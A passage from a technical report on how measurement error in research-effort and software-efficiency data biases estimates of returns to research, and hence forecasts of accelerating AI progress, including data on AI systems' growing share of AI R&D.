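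Fast hiring can push k above 1. Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff and the newcomers are 20% less productive than existing staff. Headcount doubles but effort rises by only 80%, so k is ln 2/ln 1.8, or 1.18, and a true r of 1.26 would be estimated as 1.07 (own calculation). An AI workforce grows by copying, and a copy is as productive as the original, so forecasts based on past headcounts would understate r for automated research.

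k can also be below 1. If a growing field moves into companies that keep their methods secret, the number of papers grows by a smaller percentage than effort, and the estimate of r is too high.

Noise and a wrong scale together give a slope of κλ/k. When k equals κ, the two errors cancel and the estimate of λ is right, but the estimate of r can still be wrong because noise also affects the estimate of β. In the invented field with λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, setting both k and κ to 0.8 gives estimates of 0.8 for λ and 0.44 for β, so the estimate of r is 1.83 instead of 1.6 (own calculation).

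The threshold also depends on the scale of effort, because the condition r > 1 assumes that effort under full automation rises in proportion to A. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, in which case more capable systems would add more effort than the proportional rule implies. If effort grew as A^1.2, for example, progress would accelerate at any r above 0.83 (own calculation).

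### Wrong trend

Now suppose that the proxy has the right scale but grows too fast by d log points a year, so that ln X = ln I + d t. If efficiency grows at a steady rate g_A, time and log efficiency rise together, and the regression attributes the drift to efficiency. It gets λ right but finds a β of β + λd/g_A. In terms of r (own derivation),

1/r_est = 1/r + d/g_A

If the true r is 1, efficiency growth is 1.1 and the drift is 0.2, the estimate is 0.85. When progress is steady, the growth-rate ratio gives the same wrong estimate, so agreement between the two methods is not evidence that the trend is right.

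Measured research input for US productivity grew by 5.15% a year. If a faulty wage series accounted for one percentage point of that growth, the correct growth-rate ratio would be 0.34 instead of 0.27 (own calculation).

Adding time as an explanatory variable removes a constant drift from the regression, but it also removes most of the remaining true variation in effort, which lowers κ and makes attenuation worse. If efficiency grows at an exactly constant rate, the regression can't separate time from efficiency.

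### Research outside the laboratories

The trend is also wrong if an analyst leaves out research that contributed to progress and grew at a different rate from the research counted. Erdil and colleagues call contributions from neighbouring fields "spillovers". Leaving them out does no harm if they grew at the same rate as the counted research, because this changes only the level of measured effort.

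Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, which would make their estimate of r for OpenAI too low. OpenAI more than doubled its stock of compute in a year, and AI companies were almost doubling their staff each year. Companies also owned a growing share of the world's AI chip clusters, and academia produced a shrinking share of notable models.

If the analyst included outside research, r would rise by an amount that depends on how useful that research was. Suppose company and academic research are interchangeable, and that OpenAI's own effort grew by 1.15 log points a year, outside research by 0.3 and efficiency by 1.1. The table shows the average growth of combined effort over three years and the resulting r. The figures for outside research are invented, and the results are the report's own calculations.

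| Outside share of useful research at the start | Growth of combined effort | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 1.17 |

Even in the last row, the outside share falls from 50% to about 7% in three years because company research grows much faster. The correction would be larger if companies needed outside ideas to complement their own work.

The true outside share is hard to judge. Ho and Whitfill write that academic research often inspires OpenAI's work, but they also say that outside ideas may be much less useful at the scale of the largest models. Even then, a company that tests ten published ideas and adopts one didn't have to invent that idea itself. Ho and Whitfill also say that nobody knows how much research compute academia had over time, so the correction remains guesswork.

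Erdil and colleagues think it is often futile to let the data decide which research to count. The right measure of effort should explain progress best, but commonly no available measure explains it significantly better than a model that leaves effort out.

### Uncounted AI labour

Headcount also leaves out the research that AI systems do. This error has the opposite effect. Measured effort grows too slowly, so the estimate of r is too high. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by headcount growth of 0.86 to get an r of 1.07, assuming that AI supplied only a small share of research input over the period. If AI labour added another 0.2 log points a year, r would be 0.92/1.06, or about 0.87. An addition of 0.06 would lower it to 1 (own calculations).

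Anthropic's published figures on its own use of AI show that AI labour is no longer small. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development its model, Claude, carries out. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated the degree of automation.

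Claude led about 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the work fully autonomously. If staff handed over the 26% completely and moved to the remaining tasks, each person would cover 35% more work (own calculation). In practice, staff still have to supervise Claude, but Claude also helps with the rest.

Hours are another possible measure. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Counting an agent's hour as equal to a person's would multiply measured effort by seven, which is surely too much. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck, since even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. But if each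 agent hour were equivalent to only ten minutes of an employee's time, total labour would still be twice the amount measured by headcount (own calculation).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

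The table converts such multiples into growth rates, on the assumption that AI contributed nothing in November 2022 and that by March 2026 it had multiplied each researcher's output by the given factor (own calculations).

| Output per researcher with AI | Added growth of effort per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 1.07 |
| 1.22 times | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 2 times | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| 4 times | 0.42 | 0.72 |

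These corrections are probably too large for Tadepalli's estimate, since its efficiency data end in November 2025 and much of the growth in AI labour came later. If AI labour also sped up progress in 2026, efficiency growth for the longer period should be higher than 0.92. AI labour rose abruptly, so growth was probably not steady, and the ratio would therefore differ from r even with perfect data on effort.

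Output per researcher is only one part of total research effort, which also includes compute for experiments. In Ho and Whitfill's mixture, labour has a weight of only 0.33. A fourfold gain in labour output over the same period would add 0.14 log points a year to the growth of research effort and lower their r from 0.96 to 0.85 (own calculation).

A related dispute concerns how much progress speeds up when labour becomes faster. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. In response, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, and guesses that five times would be enough. If the elasticity is constant, 1% faster labour speeds up progress by 0.19% under the 40-fold figure and by 0.43% under the fivefold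 figure. Labour that is four times as fast would then make progress 1.3 or 1.8 times as fast (own calculations).

In a regression, uncounted AI labour is an error that depends on software efficiency, because better software makes AI more useful for research. Suppose that AI help multiplies effort by A^h, so that ln I = ln X + h ln A. The regression on headcount then gets λ right but makes β too small by λh, which means that (own derivation)

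1/r_est = 1/r − h

If h is 0.2 and the true r is 1, the estimate is 1.25. The regression has counted part of the feedback from better software to more research as if it were a lack of diminishing returns. Using this r to forecast full automation would count that feedback twice.

### Feedback from results

Paper counts reflect research output as well as effort. A team that makes a discovery may write five papers instead of two without working more hours. The error in the paper count is then correlated with the disturbance u, which includes luck.

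True effort can respond to results too. A promising field attracts researchers, and a company moves staff to projects that have started to work. Economists call this endogeneity. It differs from measurement error because it would bias the estimate of λ even if the analyst knew true effort exactly.

With effort as the only explanatory variable, the slope shows both effects:

slope = [λ Var(ln I) + Cov(ln I, u) + Cov(v, u)] ÷ [Var(ln I) + Var(v)]

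Suppose that λ is 0.8, true effort has a variance of 1 and noise has a variance of 0.25. If both covariances are zero, the slope is 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. If lucky years also produce extra papers, so that Cov(v, u) is 0.2, the slope is 1.0/1.25 = 0.8, which happens to equal λ because attenuation and feedback cancel. Correcting for attenuation alone would then raise the estimate to 1.0, which is too high.

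Suppose the analyst replaces papers with perfect records of effort, but researchers move into lucky fields, so that Cov(ln I, u) is 0.2. The estimated slope is 1.0 even though no measurement noise remains (own calculations). If managers instead add people to stalled projects, effort is high when luck is bad, and the estimate of λ is too low rather than too high.

The effect on the estimate of r again depends on whether progress has been steady. If neither luck nor the error in the proxy is related to efficiency, feedback that raises the estimate of λ by b also raises the estimate of β by bδ, where δ is the slope from regressing log effort on log efficiency. The estimate of r is then (λ + b)/(β + bδ), which lies between r and 1/δ. Because 1/δ is close to the growth-rate ratio, positive feedback moves the estimate towards that ratio, while attenuation moves it away. In the invented field, if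 b is 0.2, the estimate of r rises from 1.6 to 1.72 when progress is slowing and δ is 0.4, but falls to 1.43 when progress is speeding up and δ is 1 (own calculations).

A second proxy would not solve endogeneity. If staff numbers and compute both rise when a project looks promising, both are correlated with luck, even if the company records them accurately. The analyst would need an instrument that changes effort for reasons unrelated to research prospects, such as an unexpected change in visa rules. None of the four estimation methods that Erdil and colleagues survey uses one, and all take the course of effort as given.

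Using last year's effort to explain this year's progress helps only if researchers respond to results after they appear. Researchers who can predict that progress in a field will speed up will already have moved into it last year.

### Berkson error

In classical error, the record scatters around the truth. Sometimes the truth scatters around the record instead, which statisticians call Berkson error after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. It arises when the recorded figure is a prediction or an assigned value:

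ln I = ln X + w

where w is unrelated to ln X. Substituting this into the equation for progress, with A left out for the moment, gives

ln g = constant + λ ln X + (λw + u)

The error becomes part of the disturbance, so the estimate of λ is less precise but right on average. If the regression also includes efficiency, w must be unrelated to efficiency too.

Swapping the two series in the earlier invented four-year example shows the difference. In the original, true log effort was 0, 0, 2 and 2, measured log effort was −1, 1, 1 and 3, and the estimated slope was half the true λ of 0.8. If measured log effort is instead 0, 0, 2 and 2 and true log effort is −1, 1, 1 and 3, log progress is −0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 2.4. It averages 0 in the years when measured log effort is 0 and 1.6 in the years when it is 2, so the slope is 1.6/2 = 0.8. An analyst who mistook this for classical error and divided by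 a reliability of one half would get 1.6, twice the true value.

Interpolated headcounts can have errors of this kind. Suppose a company counts its staff accurately at the start of 2022 and the start of 2024, and the analyst estimates the log count at the start of 2023 as the midpoint of the two log counts. If yearly growth varies randomly around a constant average, the midpoint is the best prediction from the two counts, and the true figure scatters around it. The same holds for yearly changes, which the analyst estimates as half the two-year change.

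But an error in either of the original counts is still classical, and it carries over into the interpolated values. The midpoint of two counts with independent errors has half the error variance of either count (own calculation). The prediction also fails if hiring follows results, since the company may have hired most of its new staff just after a breakthrough.

Carrying an old figure forward, as Whitfill and Wu did with training compute, is worse than interpolating. Yearly changes calculated from such a series would show no growth in the first year and two years' growth in the second. If growth is independent from year to year, carrying every second figure forward gives an estimate of at most half of λ, while interpolating gives all of λ (own calculation).

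Setting research compute at a third of training compute also assigns a value instead of measuring it. If the true ratio varies for reasons unrelated to training compute, progress or efficiency, this produces a Berkson error, which does not shrink the estimate of λ. If the ratio falls as companies' training runs grow, the error is one of scale.

### Errors in software efficiency

Overestimating efficiency (A) at the start of an interval lowers its measured growth over that interval. In the regression, this combination of higher efficiency and slower growth looks like ideas getting harder to find.

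Let G be the growth of log efficiency over one interval, and let κ_A be the conditional reliability of log efficiency: the share of its variation that is true, after adjusting for effort. If the reading errors are small and independent, the regression finds (own derivation)

β_est = κ_A β + (1 − κ_A)/G

This is a weighted average of β and 1/G. More frequent readings make G smaller and 1/G larger, so the estimate of β is too high unless progress between readings is large. Because efficiency and effort rise together, the estimate of λ also rises, by γ times the increase in the estimate of β, where γ is the slope from regressing log efficiency on log effort.

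The table compares yearly and half-yearly readings for the invented field used earlier, which has steady progress of 0.5 a year, a κ_A of 0.9 and a γ of 1.28 (own calculations).

| Readings | Estimated λ | Estimated β | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Yearly | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.53 |
| Half-yearly | 1.25 | 0.85 | 1.47 |

Here r falls only slightly. It falls more when effort has moved independently of efficiency, because γ is then small and λ hardly rises. If progress has slowed enough for γ to exceed r, the estimate of r rises instead. If the analyst assumes a value for λ, the error changes only the estimate of β, so r falls in proportion.

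This may help explain why the estimate of λ for US productivity, 1.33, is implausibly high. Productivity grew by only 1.41% a year, so 1/G is about 71 and very small errors matter. Suppose the true β is 3.1, the value that Bloom and co-authors found. Random errors of about 1% in each year's productivity figure would raise β to 5.42, the value in the fit by Erdil and colleagues, and λ from 0.71 to 1.33. But r would barely change, from 0.23 to 0.245 (own calculations, using the regression formula as a guide to a maximum likelihood fit). Errors of 1% are easy to imagine, since productivity figures drop in recessions when machines stand idle, even though the technology is no worse. However, the standard error of β is about 2.5, so chance could also explain the gap.

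When the same error enters both the measured level and measured growth, an analyst can correct for it by using the reading before the start of the interval as an instrument for the level. If errors are independent across readings, the error in that earlier reading is unrelated to measured growth.

Estimates of efficiency can also have the wrong scale or trend. Erdil and colleagues call efficiency a latent variable because nobody observes it directly and analysts have to infer it with a model. The result can depend heavily on the choice of model and data. For example, Chinese productivity grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004 according to official output figures, but hardly grew at all according to another widely used dataset. In software, the same innovation may also save a large share of the compute in a big application and very little in a small one, so no single number describes the gain.

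If measured log efficiency is m times true log efficiency, the estimate of λ is unaffected, the estimate of β is divided by m and the estimate of r is multiplied by m (own derivation). For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues divided gains in Elo points by 143 to get log efficiency. If the right divisor were 118, log efficiency would have grown about 21% faster than they calculated, and their estimate of r would rise from 0.825 to 1.0 (own calculation).

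### Direction of each bias

The table shows how each error affects regression estimates of λ and r when the analyst estimates λ and β together. The entries for a wrong trend assume that efficiency grew at a steady rate.

| Error | Example | Effect on λ | Effect on r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy responds too strongly to effort (k above 1) | Headcount when new staff are less productive | Too low | Too low |
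| Proxy responds too weakly (k below 1) | Papers when more research becomes secret | Too high | Too high |
| Proxy grows too fast | Company effort without slower-growing academic research | None | Too low |
| Proxy grows too slowly | Headcount without AI labour | None | Too high |
| Proxy rises with good luck | Extra papers after a discovery | Too high, unless attenuation outweighs it | Towards the growth-rate ratio if λ is too high |
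| True effort rises with good luck (endogeneity) | Researchers moving to promising fields | Too high | Towards the growth-rate ratio |
| Berkson error | Interpolation between accurate headcounts | None, but less precise | None, but less precise |
| Random noise in efficiency | Small errors in each reading of A | Usually too high | Slightly too low if progress is steady |
| Wrong scale in efficiency | The conversion of Elo points | None | Wrong by the same factor as log efficiency |

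## Bounds from reversing the regression

When the error in a proxy is purely random, an analyst can bound λ without knowing how large the error is. The ordinary regression gives the lower bound, and a reverse regression, with the proxy as the dependent variable, gives the upper bound. Together, the two regressions also bound β and r.

### One explanatory variable

Leave software efficiency out for the moment. The ordinary regression of log progress on log measured effort has a slope of λR, where R is the proxy's reliability. The reverse regression swaps the two variables, so its slope is the same covariance divided by the variance of log progress:

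reverse slope = λ Var(ln I) ÷ [λ² Var(ln I) + Var(u)]

This slope measures effort per unit of progress. To compare it with λ, the analyst inverts it:

inverted slope = λ + Var(u) ÷ [λ Var(ln I)]

If λ is positive, the inverted slope is above λ. The noise v no longer causes bias because it is now in the dependent variable. The disturbance u, which caused no bias before, now acts as noise in the explanatory variable, making the reverse slope too small and its inverse too large.

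The ordinary regression is right if all the scatter around the line comes from luck in research, and the reverse regression is right if it all comes from noise in the proxy. Usually both contribute, and the true slope lies between the two estimates.

The four invented years from the third section illustrate both bounds. Measured log effort was −1, 1, 1 and 3, and the true λ was 0.8. Adding disturbances of 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and 0.4 makes log progress 0.4, −0.4, 1.2 and 2.0. The covariance is then 0.8, the variance of measured effort is 2 and the variance of progress is 0.8. The ordinary slope is 0.8/2 = 0.4. The reverse slope is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and its inverse is also 1. The true λ lies between 0.4 and 1. Without the disturbances, the inverted slope would have been exactly 0.8.

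Dividing the ordinary slope by the inverted slope gives R-squared (not the square of the reliability R), which is the share of the variance in log progress that the regression accounts for. In the example, R-squared is 0.4. An ordinary slope of 0.6 with an R-squared of 0.9 implies that λ is between 0.6 and 0.67. With the same slope and an R-squared of 0.3, which Hausman describes as common in data that compare people or firms at one time, the upper limit is 2. Random noise in measured progress lowers R-squared but not the ordinary slope, so it raises the upper limit.

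*Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation* (Erickson, 1993) traces the result to Corrado Gini in 1921. Frisch derived it in *Statistical Confluence Analysis by Means of Complete Regression Systems* (1934) by asking which combinations of error in the two variables could produce the observed correlation. The two regressions are the extreme cases. Every slope between them fits the data equally well, so narrowing the range requires information from outside the regression.

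### Removing software efficiency first

The Jones regression also includes log efficiency. Erickson analyses the case in which efficiency is accurate and only effort is noisy. The analyst first removes efficiency from both log progress and log measured effort, then regresses each set of residuals on the other. Dividing the ordinary slope by the inverted slope now gives the partial R-squared. This is the share of the variation in progress left over after adjusting for efficiency that measured effort accounts for. Writing λ_est and β_est for the ordinary estimates,

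λ_est ≤ λ ≤ λ_est ÷ partial R-squared

Since λ_est is κλ, this amounts to saying that the conditional reliability κ is at least as high as the partial R-squared.

The limits on β follow from those on λ. As the fourth section showed, noise in effort does not change −β + λδ, where δ is the slope from regressing log effort on log efficiency. Each possible λ therefore implies one value of β:

β = β_est + (λ − λ_est)δ

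and r is λ divided by that β. In the invented field with λ = 0.8, β = 0.5, δ = 0.4 and κ = 0.6, the ordinary estimates are 0.48 for λ and 0.37 for β. Suppose that the partial R-squared is 0.36. Then λ is between 0.48 and 1.33, β between 0.37 and 0.71, and r between 1.29 and 1.87, a range that includes the true 1.6 (own calculations).

The range for r is much narrower than the range for λ because β rises with λ. Even with a partial R-squared of almost zero, r could not exceed 1/δ, or 2.5. If progress is speeding up, the ordinary estimate of r is too high, so it is the upper bound and the reverse regression gives the lower bound.

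### Limits for Stockfish and US productivity

Erdil and colleagues do not report a partial R-squared for Stockfish. The table shows the upper limits that different values would imply, starting from their estimates of 0.39 for λ, 0.48 for β and 0.82 for r, with a δ of 0.42 (own calculations).

| Assumed partial R-squared | Upper limit for λ | Upper limit for β | Upper limit for r |
|---|---|---|---|
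| 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.23 |
| 0.2 | 1.96 | 1.13 | 1.74 |
| 0.09 | 4.36 | 2.13 | 2.05 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. The estimate of λ is about five standard errors from zero, which in an ordinary regression with about 250 observations corresponds to a partial R-squared of about 0.09. The p-value of 0.004 for the hypothesis that effort has no effect suggests an even lower value of about 0.03 (own calculations). Neither conversion is exact for a model with heavy-tailed shocks, but both suggest that 0.5 and even 0.2 are too high.

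Reversing the regression therefore adds little for Stockfish. It gives an upper limit of 2.05, not far below the limit of 2.4 already given by the ratio of growth rates. Assuming that λ is at most 1 gives a tighter limit of 1.37.

The partial R-squared can be low even if effort matters a lot. Stockfish's developers measure efficiency often, so luck and noise in the ratings account for much of the variation in growth between measurements. Combining several intervals into one would average some of this out and probably raise the partial R-squared, but it would leave fewer observations.

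For US productivity, the estimated λ of 1.33 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a partial R-squared of about 0.04. The upper limit for λ is therefore about 33, too high to be useful in practice (own calculations). But r still lies between 0.245 and 0.27 (see the fourth section).

### Why a high R-squared can mislead

Hausman's exception for time series with a high R-squared holds for one explanatory variable with random errors. Research data seldom meet those conditions.

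In the US data, the correlation between log effort and log productivity is 0.974. A regression of one on the other therefore has an R-squared of 0.95, and the ordinary and inverted slopes differ by only 5%. However, the slope in that regression is close to the ratio of the two growth rates, which random noise hardly affects, and is not λ. The bounds on λ depend on the partial R-squared, which is about 0.04.

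The overall R-squared of the Jones regression can mislead in the same way. Suppose efficiency alone explains 90% of the variance in the rate of progress, and adding effort raises this to 92%. Effort then explains only 2 of the 10 percentage points that efficiency leaves unexplained, so the partial R-squared is 0.2 and λ could be five times the estimate. Using the overall R-squared of 0.92 instead would wrongly imply that λ is within 9% of the estimate (own calculation).

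A wrong trend in measured effort is worse, because it doesn't lower R-squared. If efficiency grows by 1.1 log points a year and OpenAI's staff by 0.85, both in straight lines, the ordinary and inverted slopes are both 1.29 and R-squared is 1. But if true effort, including compute, grew by 1.15, the correct slope is 0.96, which lies outside the bounds (own calculation).

Frisch warned about a related problem in 1934. If three variables obey two exact linear relations, the observations all lie on one line, and a regression that uses all three has no unique answer because each coefficient is zero divided by zero. Small errors turn this into one error divided by another, which looks like an ordinary estimate but has only a "fictitious determinateness created by random errors". Frisch believed that a substantial part of the regression work then done on economic data was nonsense for this reason.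 The Jones regression comes close to this case when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially and progress is steady.

### Several noisy variables

Efficiency is also an estimate, so an analyst may want to allow for noise in both explanatory variables. Frisch ran the regression with each variable in turn as the one explained, and plotted how far the results spread. He proved his result for only two variables and considered his work on larger sets unfit to publish. Aldrich, in *Reiersøl, Geary and the Idea of Instrumental Variables*, notes that Tjalling Koopmans extended the two-variable result in 1937.

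Leamer and Klepper (1984), in *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables*, worked out when the method gives bounds, assuming that the errors are unrelated to one another and to the true variables. With two explanatory variables, the analyst runs three regressions and rearranges each so that progress is on the left. If each coefficient has the same sign in all three, the true values lie inside the triangle formed by the three estimates. If any coefficient changes sign, the method gives no bounds.

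The table shows the three regressions for the invented field, assuming that the variance in measured effort not explained by efficiency is a tenth of the variance of log efficiency (own calculations).

| Variable explained | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress | 0.48 | 0.37 | 1.29 |
| Measured effort | 1.33 | 0.71 | 1.87 |
| Software efficiency | 0.92 | 0.66 | 1.40 |

The signs agree, so the triangle contains all possible pairs of λ and β. The third estimate allows new combinations of the two but does not widen the range of λ, β, or r.

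In the Jones regression, the signs agree whenever the ordinary estimates of λ and β are both positive and measured effort and efficiency are positively correlated (own derivation). They disagree when noise has turned the estimate of β negative, which can happen if progress is speeding up. In the fourth section's example, κ is 0.3, the estimated β is −0.06, and the ordinary estimate of λ is 0.24. If luck causes 40% of the variation in progress that efficiency leaves unexplained, the regression with efficiency as the dependent variable gives a λ of −4.1 (own calculation), so the signs disagree and the data provide no bounds.

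The reason is that when the signs disagree, the data are consistent with true effort and true efficiency being perfectly collinear, with noise hiding the collinearity in the measured values. No regression could then separate their effects. *Consistent sets of estimates for regressions with correlated or uncorrelated measurement errors* (Bekker, Kapteyn and Wansbeek, 1985) cites an example by Leamer in which very small errors in some variables were enough to make this possible.

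Research on economic growth offers a test on real data. Economists regress a country's growth on its starting income and other characteristics. The coefficient on starting income, which plays much the same role as β, shows how fast growth slows as a country gets richer. Temple (1998), in *Robustness tests of the augmented Solow model*, found that these convergence rates are highly sensitive to measurement error. According to Arcand and Dagenais (2005), in *Errors in Variables and the Empirics of Economic Growth*, Temple used Leamer and Klepper's method. Arcand and Dagenais also point out that a country that measures one quantity badly probably measures others badly too. If that makes the errors move together, the assumption that they are unrelated is false.

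### Narrowing the range with outside information

An analyst who can rule out very noisy data gets tighter bounds. Chalak and Kim (2019) describe three ways to do this in *Measurement Error in Multiple Equations*.

One way to get a lower upper limit on r is to set a minimum for the proxy's reliability. Suppose that efficiency accounts for half the variance in Stockfish's log test counts and that the counts are at least 90% reliable. Then κ is at least (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, and r is at most 0.95. This limit is below the threshold of 1, unlike any that the reverse regression is likely to give. But it depends entirely on the assumed 90% minimum. With a minimum of 80%, κ could be as low as 0.6 and r as high as 1.12 (own calculations).

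Another way to tighten the bounds is to cap how well perfect data on effort could explain progress. The partial R-squared equals κ times the figure that perfect data would give. If the observed figure is 0.2 and luck matters so much that even perfect data would give at most 0.4, κ must be at least 0.5, which lowers the upper limit for Stockfish's r from 1.74 to 1.23 (own calculation). Such a cap suits research with rare, large breakthroughs. The reverse regression alone allows true effort to explain all the remaining variation in progress, which is very unlikely for a program whose efficiency jumped when developers added a neural network.

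The third is to use the same proxy in several equations. Chalak and Kim studied how cash flow affects firms' investment, saving and debt, with a noisy proxy for the return on new capital in all three equations. Because κ is the same in each equation, the highest partial R-squared sets the minimum κ for all three. Analysing the equations together narrowed the ranges considerably and sometimes determined the sign of an effect.

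For software, the analyst would need another outcome that depends on the same research effort. The number of accepted changes to Stockfish would be a poor choice because small variations of one idea can inflate both that number and the test count. Noise in the proxy would then look like a strong effect of effort.

When several variables are noisy, Bekker and colleagues start from a maximum error variance for each. If the errors are unrelated, the analyst corrects the regression for every combination of zero and maximum noise, and the true coefficients lie within the shape that the results span. Two noisy variables require four regressions. In the invented field, suppose that noise makes up at most 15% of the variance of measured effort and at most 2% of the variance of measured efficiency. Then λ is between 0.48 and 0.86, β between 0.37 and 0.53, and r between 1.29 and 1.61 (own calculations).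 Without these limits, r could be as high as 1.87.

Restrictions on the coefficients can also narrow the bounds, but the data may contradict them. *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Restricted Regressions with Errors in All Variables* (Klepper and Stapleton, 1987) shows that if a restriction is wrong, no coefficient values satisfy it once the limits on noise are tight enough. For US productivity, the ordinary estimate of λ is 1.33, and random noise in effort can only bias it downward, so no possible values remain if λ is restricted to at most 1. However, the standard error is about 0.8, so chance alone could explain the conflict.

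### When the bounds fail

Both limits assume that the noise in effort is unrelated to the disturbance. If lucky periods also raise the proxy, as when a discovery leads to extra papers, the noise and the disturbance are positively correlated. Frisch and Erickson both show that λ could then take any value unless the analyst can bound the correlation.

Erickson shows that if the correlation between the errors is known to be below a critical value, λ is positive and has a finite upper limit. The critical value is the partial correlation between progress and the proxy, which is the square root of the partial R-squared. The table applies Erickson's formulas to Stockfish, assuming a partial R-squared of 0.2, which gives a critical value of 0.45 (own calculations).

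| Highest possible correlation between noise and disturbance | λ | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39–1.96 | 0.82–1.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.38–2.05 | 0.80–1.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.30–2.60 | 0.68–1.86 |
| 0.45 or more | Any value | Any value |

A modest positive correlation barely changes the bounds, but they disappear abruptly when the correlation reaches a critical value, which is only 0.3 if the partial R-squared is 0.09. A negative correlation does not change the original bounds.

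Noise in efficiency causes a different problem, because an error in measuring A affects both sides of the equation. Leamer and Klepper's triangle does not cover errors linked in this way. In the sixth section's example, noise in yearly efficiency readings raised the ordinary estimate of λ from 0.8 to 0.99, so that estimate was no longer a lower bound. Bekker and colleagues' version for linked errors confines the coefficients to an ellipse, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, but the analyst must first set limits on how large the errors are and how they move together.

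The limits are also estimates, and short series make them very imprecise. For example, a partial R-squared of 0.5 from ten yearly observations suggests that λ is at most twice its estimate. But an approximate 95% confidence interval for that partial R-squared runs from about 0.01 to 0.87, so the upper limit could be anywhere from 1.15 to more than 100 times the estimate. For US productivity, even 66 observations don't give λ an upper limit, because the interval for the partial correlation includes zero (own calculations).

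Erickson remarks that economists rarely use the bounds on a noisy variable's own slope because they are usually too wide. The bounds on the other coefficients are often narrower. In the Jones regression, the range for β is δ times as wide as the range for λ, so it is narrow if effort has moved almost independently of efficiency. If the two have moved closely together, λ and β may both be almost unbounded while r stays within a narrow range, as it does for US productivity.

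## Second measures and reliability corrections

Reversing the regression gives only a range for λ, and the range is often too wide to use. An analyst with a second measure of the same research effort can estimate λ itself if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. An analyst with only one measure can still correct the estimate with outside information on how noisy that measure is.

### One proxy as an instrument for another

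Suppose that two proxies measure the same effort with separate errors:

ln X₁ = ln I + v₁ and ln X₂ = ln I + v₂

Each error meets the classical assumptions, and the two errors are unrelated to each other. Leave software efficiency out for the moment. The covariance of progress with the second proxy is λ Var(ln I). The covariance of the two proxies is Var(ln I), because effort is all they have in common. Therefore

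Cov(ln g, ln X₂) ÷ Cov(ln X₁, ln X₂) = λ

The second proxy is an instrument for the first. The ordinary slope divides by Var(ln X₁), which includes noise, and the instrument replaces that variance with the covariance of the two proxies, which does not include it.

The same pair gives the first proxy's reliability, R₁ = Cov(ln X₁, ln X₂) ÷ Var(ln X₁). If the analyst divides the ordinary slope on the first proxy by R₁, Var(ln X₁) cancels and leaves

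Cov(ln g, ln X₁) ÷ Cov(ln X₁, ln X₂)

This is the instrumental estimate with the two proxies swapped. Instrumenting and dividing by reliability are therefore two forms of the same correction, and Hausman notes this interpretation of reliability corrections.

To control for efficiency, the analyst regresses log progress and both proxies on it, then applies the same formulas to the residuals. The second formula then gives the conditional reliability κ instead of R. The table shows the results for the invented field with λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.4. After the adjustment, true effort has a variance of 0.06, and the two errors have variances of 0.04 and 0.09 (own calculations).

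| After adjusting for efficiency | First proxy | Second proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Covariance with progress | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Ordinary estimate of λ | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Covariance with the other proxy | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| κ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Corrected estimate of λ | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The difficulty parameter, β, also needs correcting. With the first proxy, the ordinary estimate of β is 0.37, and adding (0.80 − 0.48) × 0.4 raises it to 0.5, so r is 0.80/0.5 = 1.6. Correcting only λ would give an r of 0.80/0.37 = 2.15.

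The correlation between the two proxies is 0.49, which lies between the two values of κ but is not the reliability of either proxy. Treating it as a reliability and dividing 0.48 by it would give a λ of 0.98.

An instrument does not need the right scale. If the second proxy responds twice as strongly to effort as it should, both covariances in the first formula double and the estimate of λ does not change. The result of the reliability formula does change, because only one of its two terms doubles. If the proxy in the equation has the wrong scale k, instrumenting corrects for the noise but still gives λ/k.

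### Using both measures at once

In a small sample, instrumenting the first proxy with the second gives a different answer from instrumenting the second with the first. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, proposed an estimator that combines the two, which they call obviously related instrumental variables. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, sets out the steps:

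1. Stack two copies of the data. The outcome is the same in both, but the explanatory variable is the first measure in the top copy and the second measure in the bottom copy.
2. In the top copy, predict the first measure from the second. In the bottom copy, predict the second from the first.
3. Regress the outcome on the predictions, with one slope for both copies and a separate constant for each.
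4. Calculate standard errors that treat the two copies of each observation as one, since copying the data adds no information.

The slope is an average of the two instrumental estimates, with more weight on the one whose instrument is less noisy (own derivation).

Healy reports 10,000 simulated samples of 100 people in which two characteristics have a true correlation of 1 and the analyst measures each twice.

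| Noise share of each measure's variance | Correlation of single measures | Correlation of averaged measures | Combined instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
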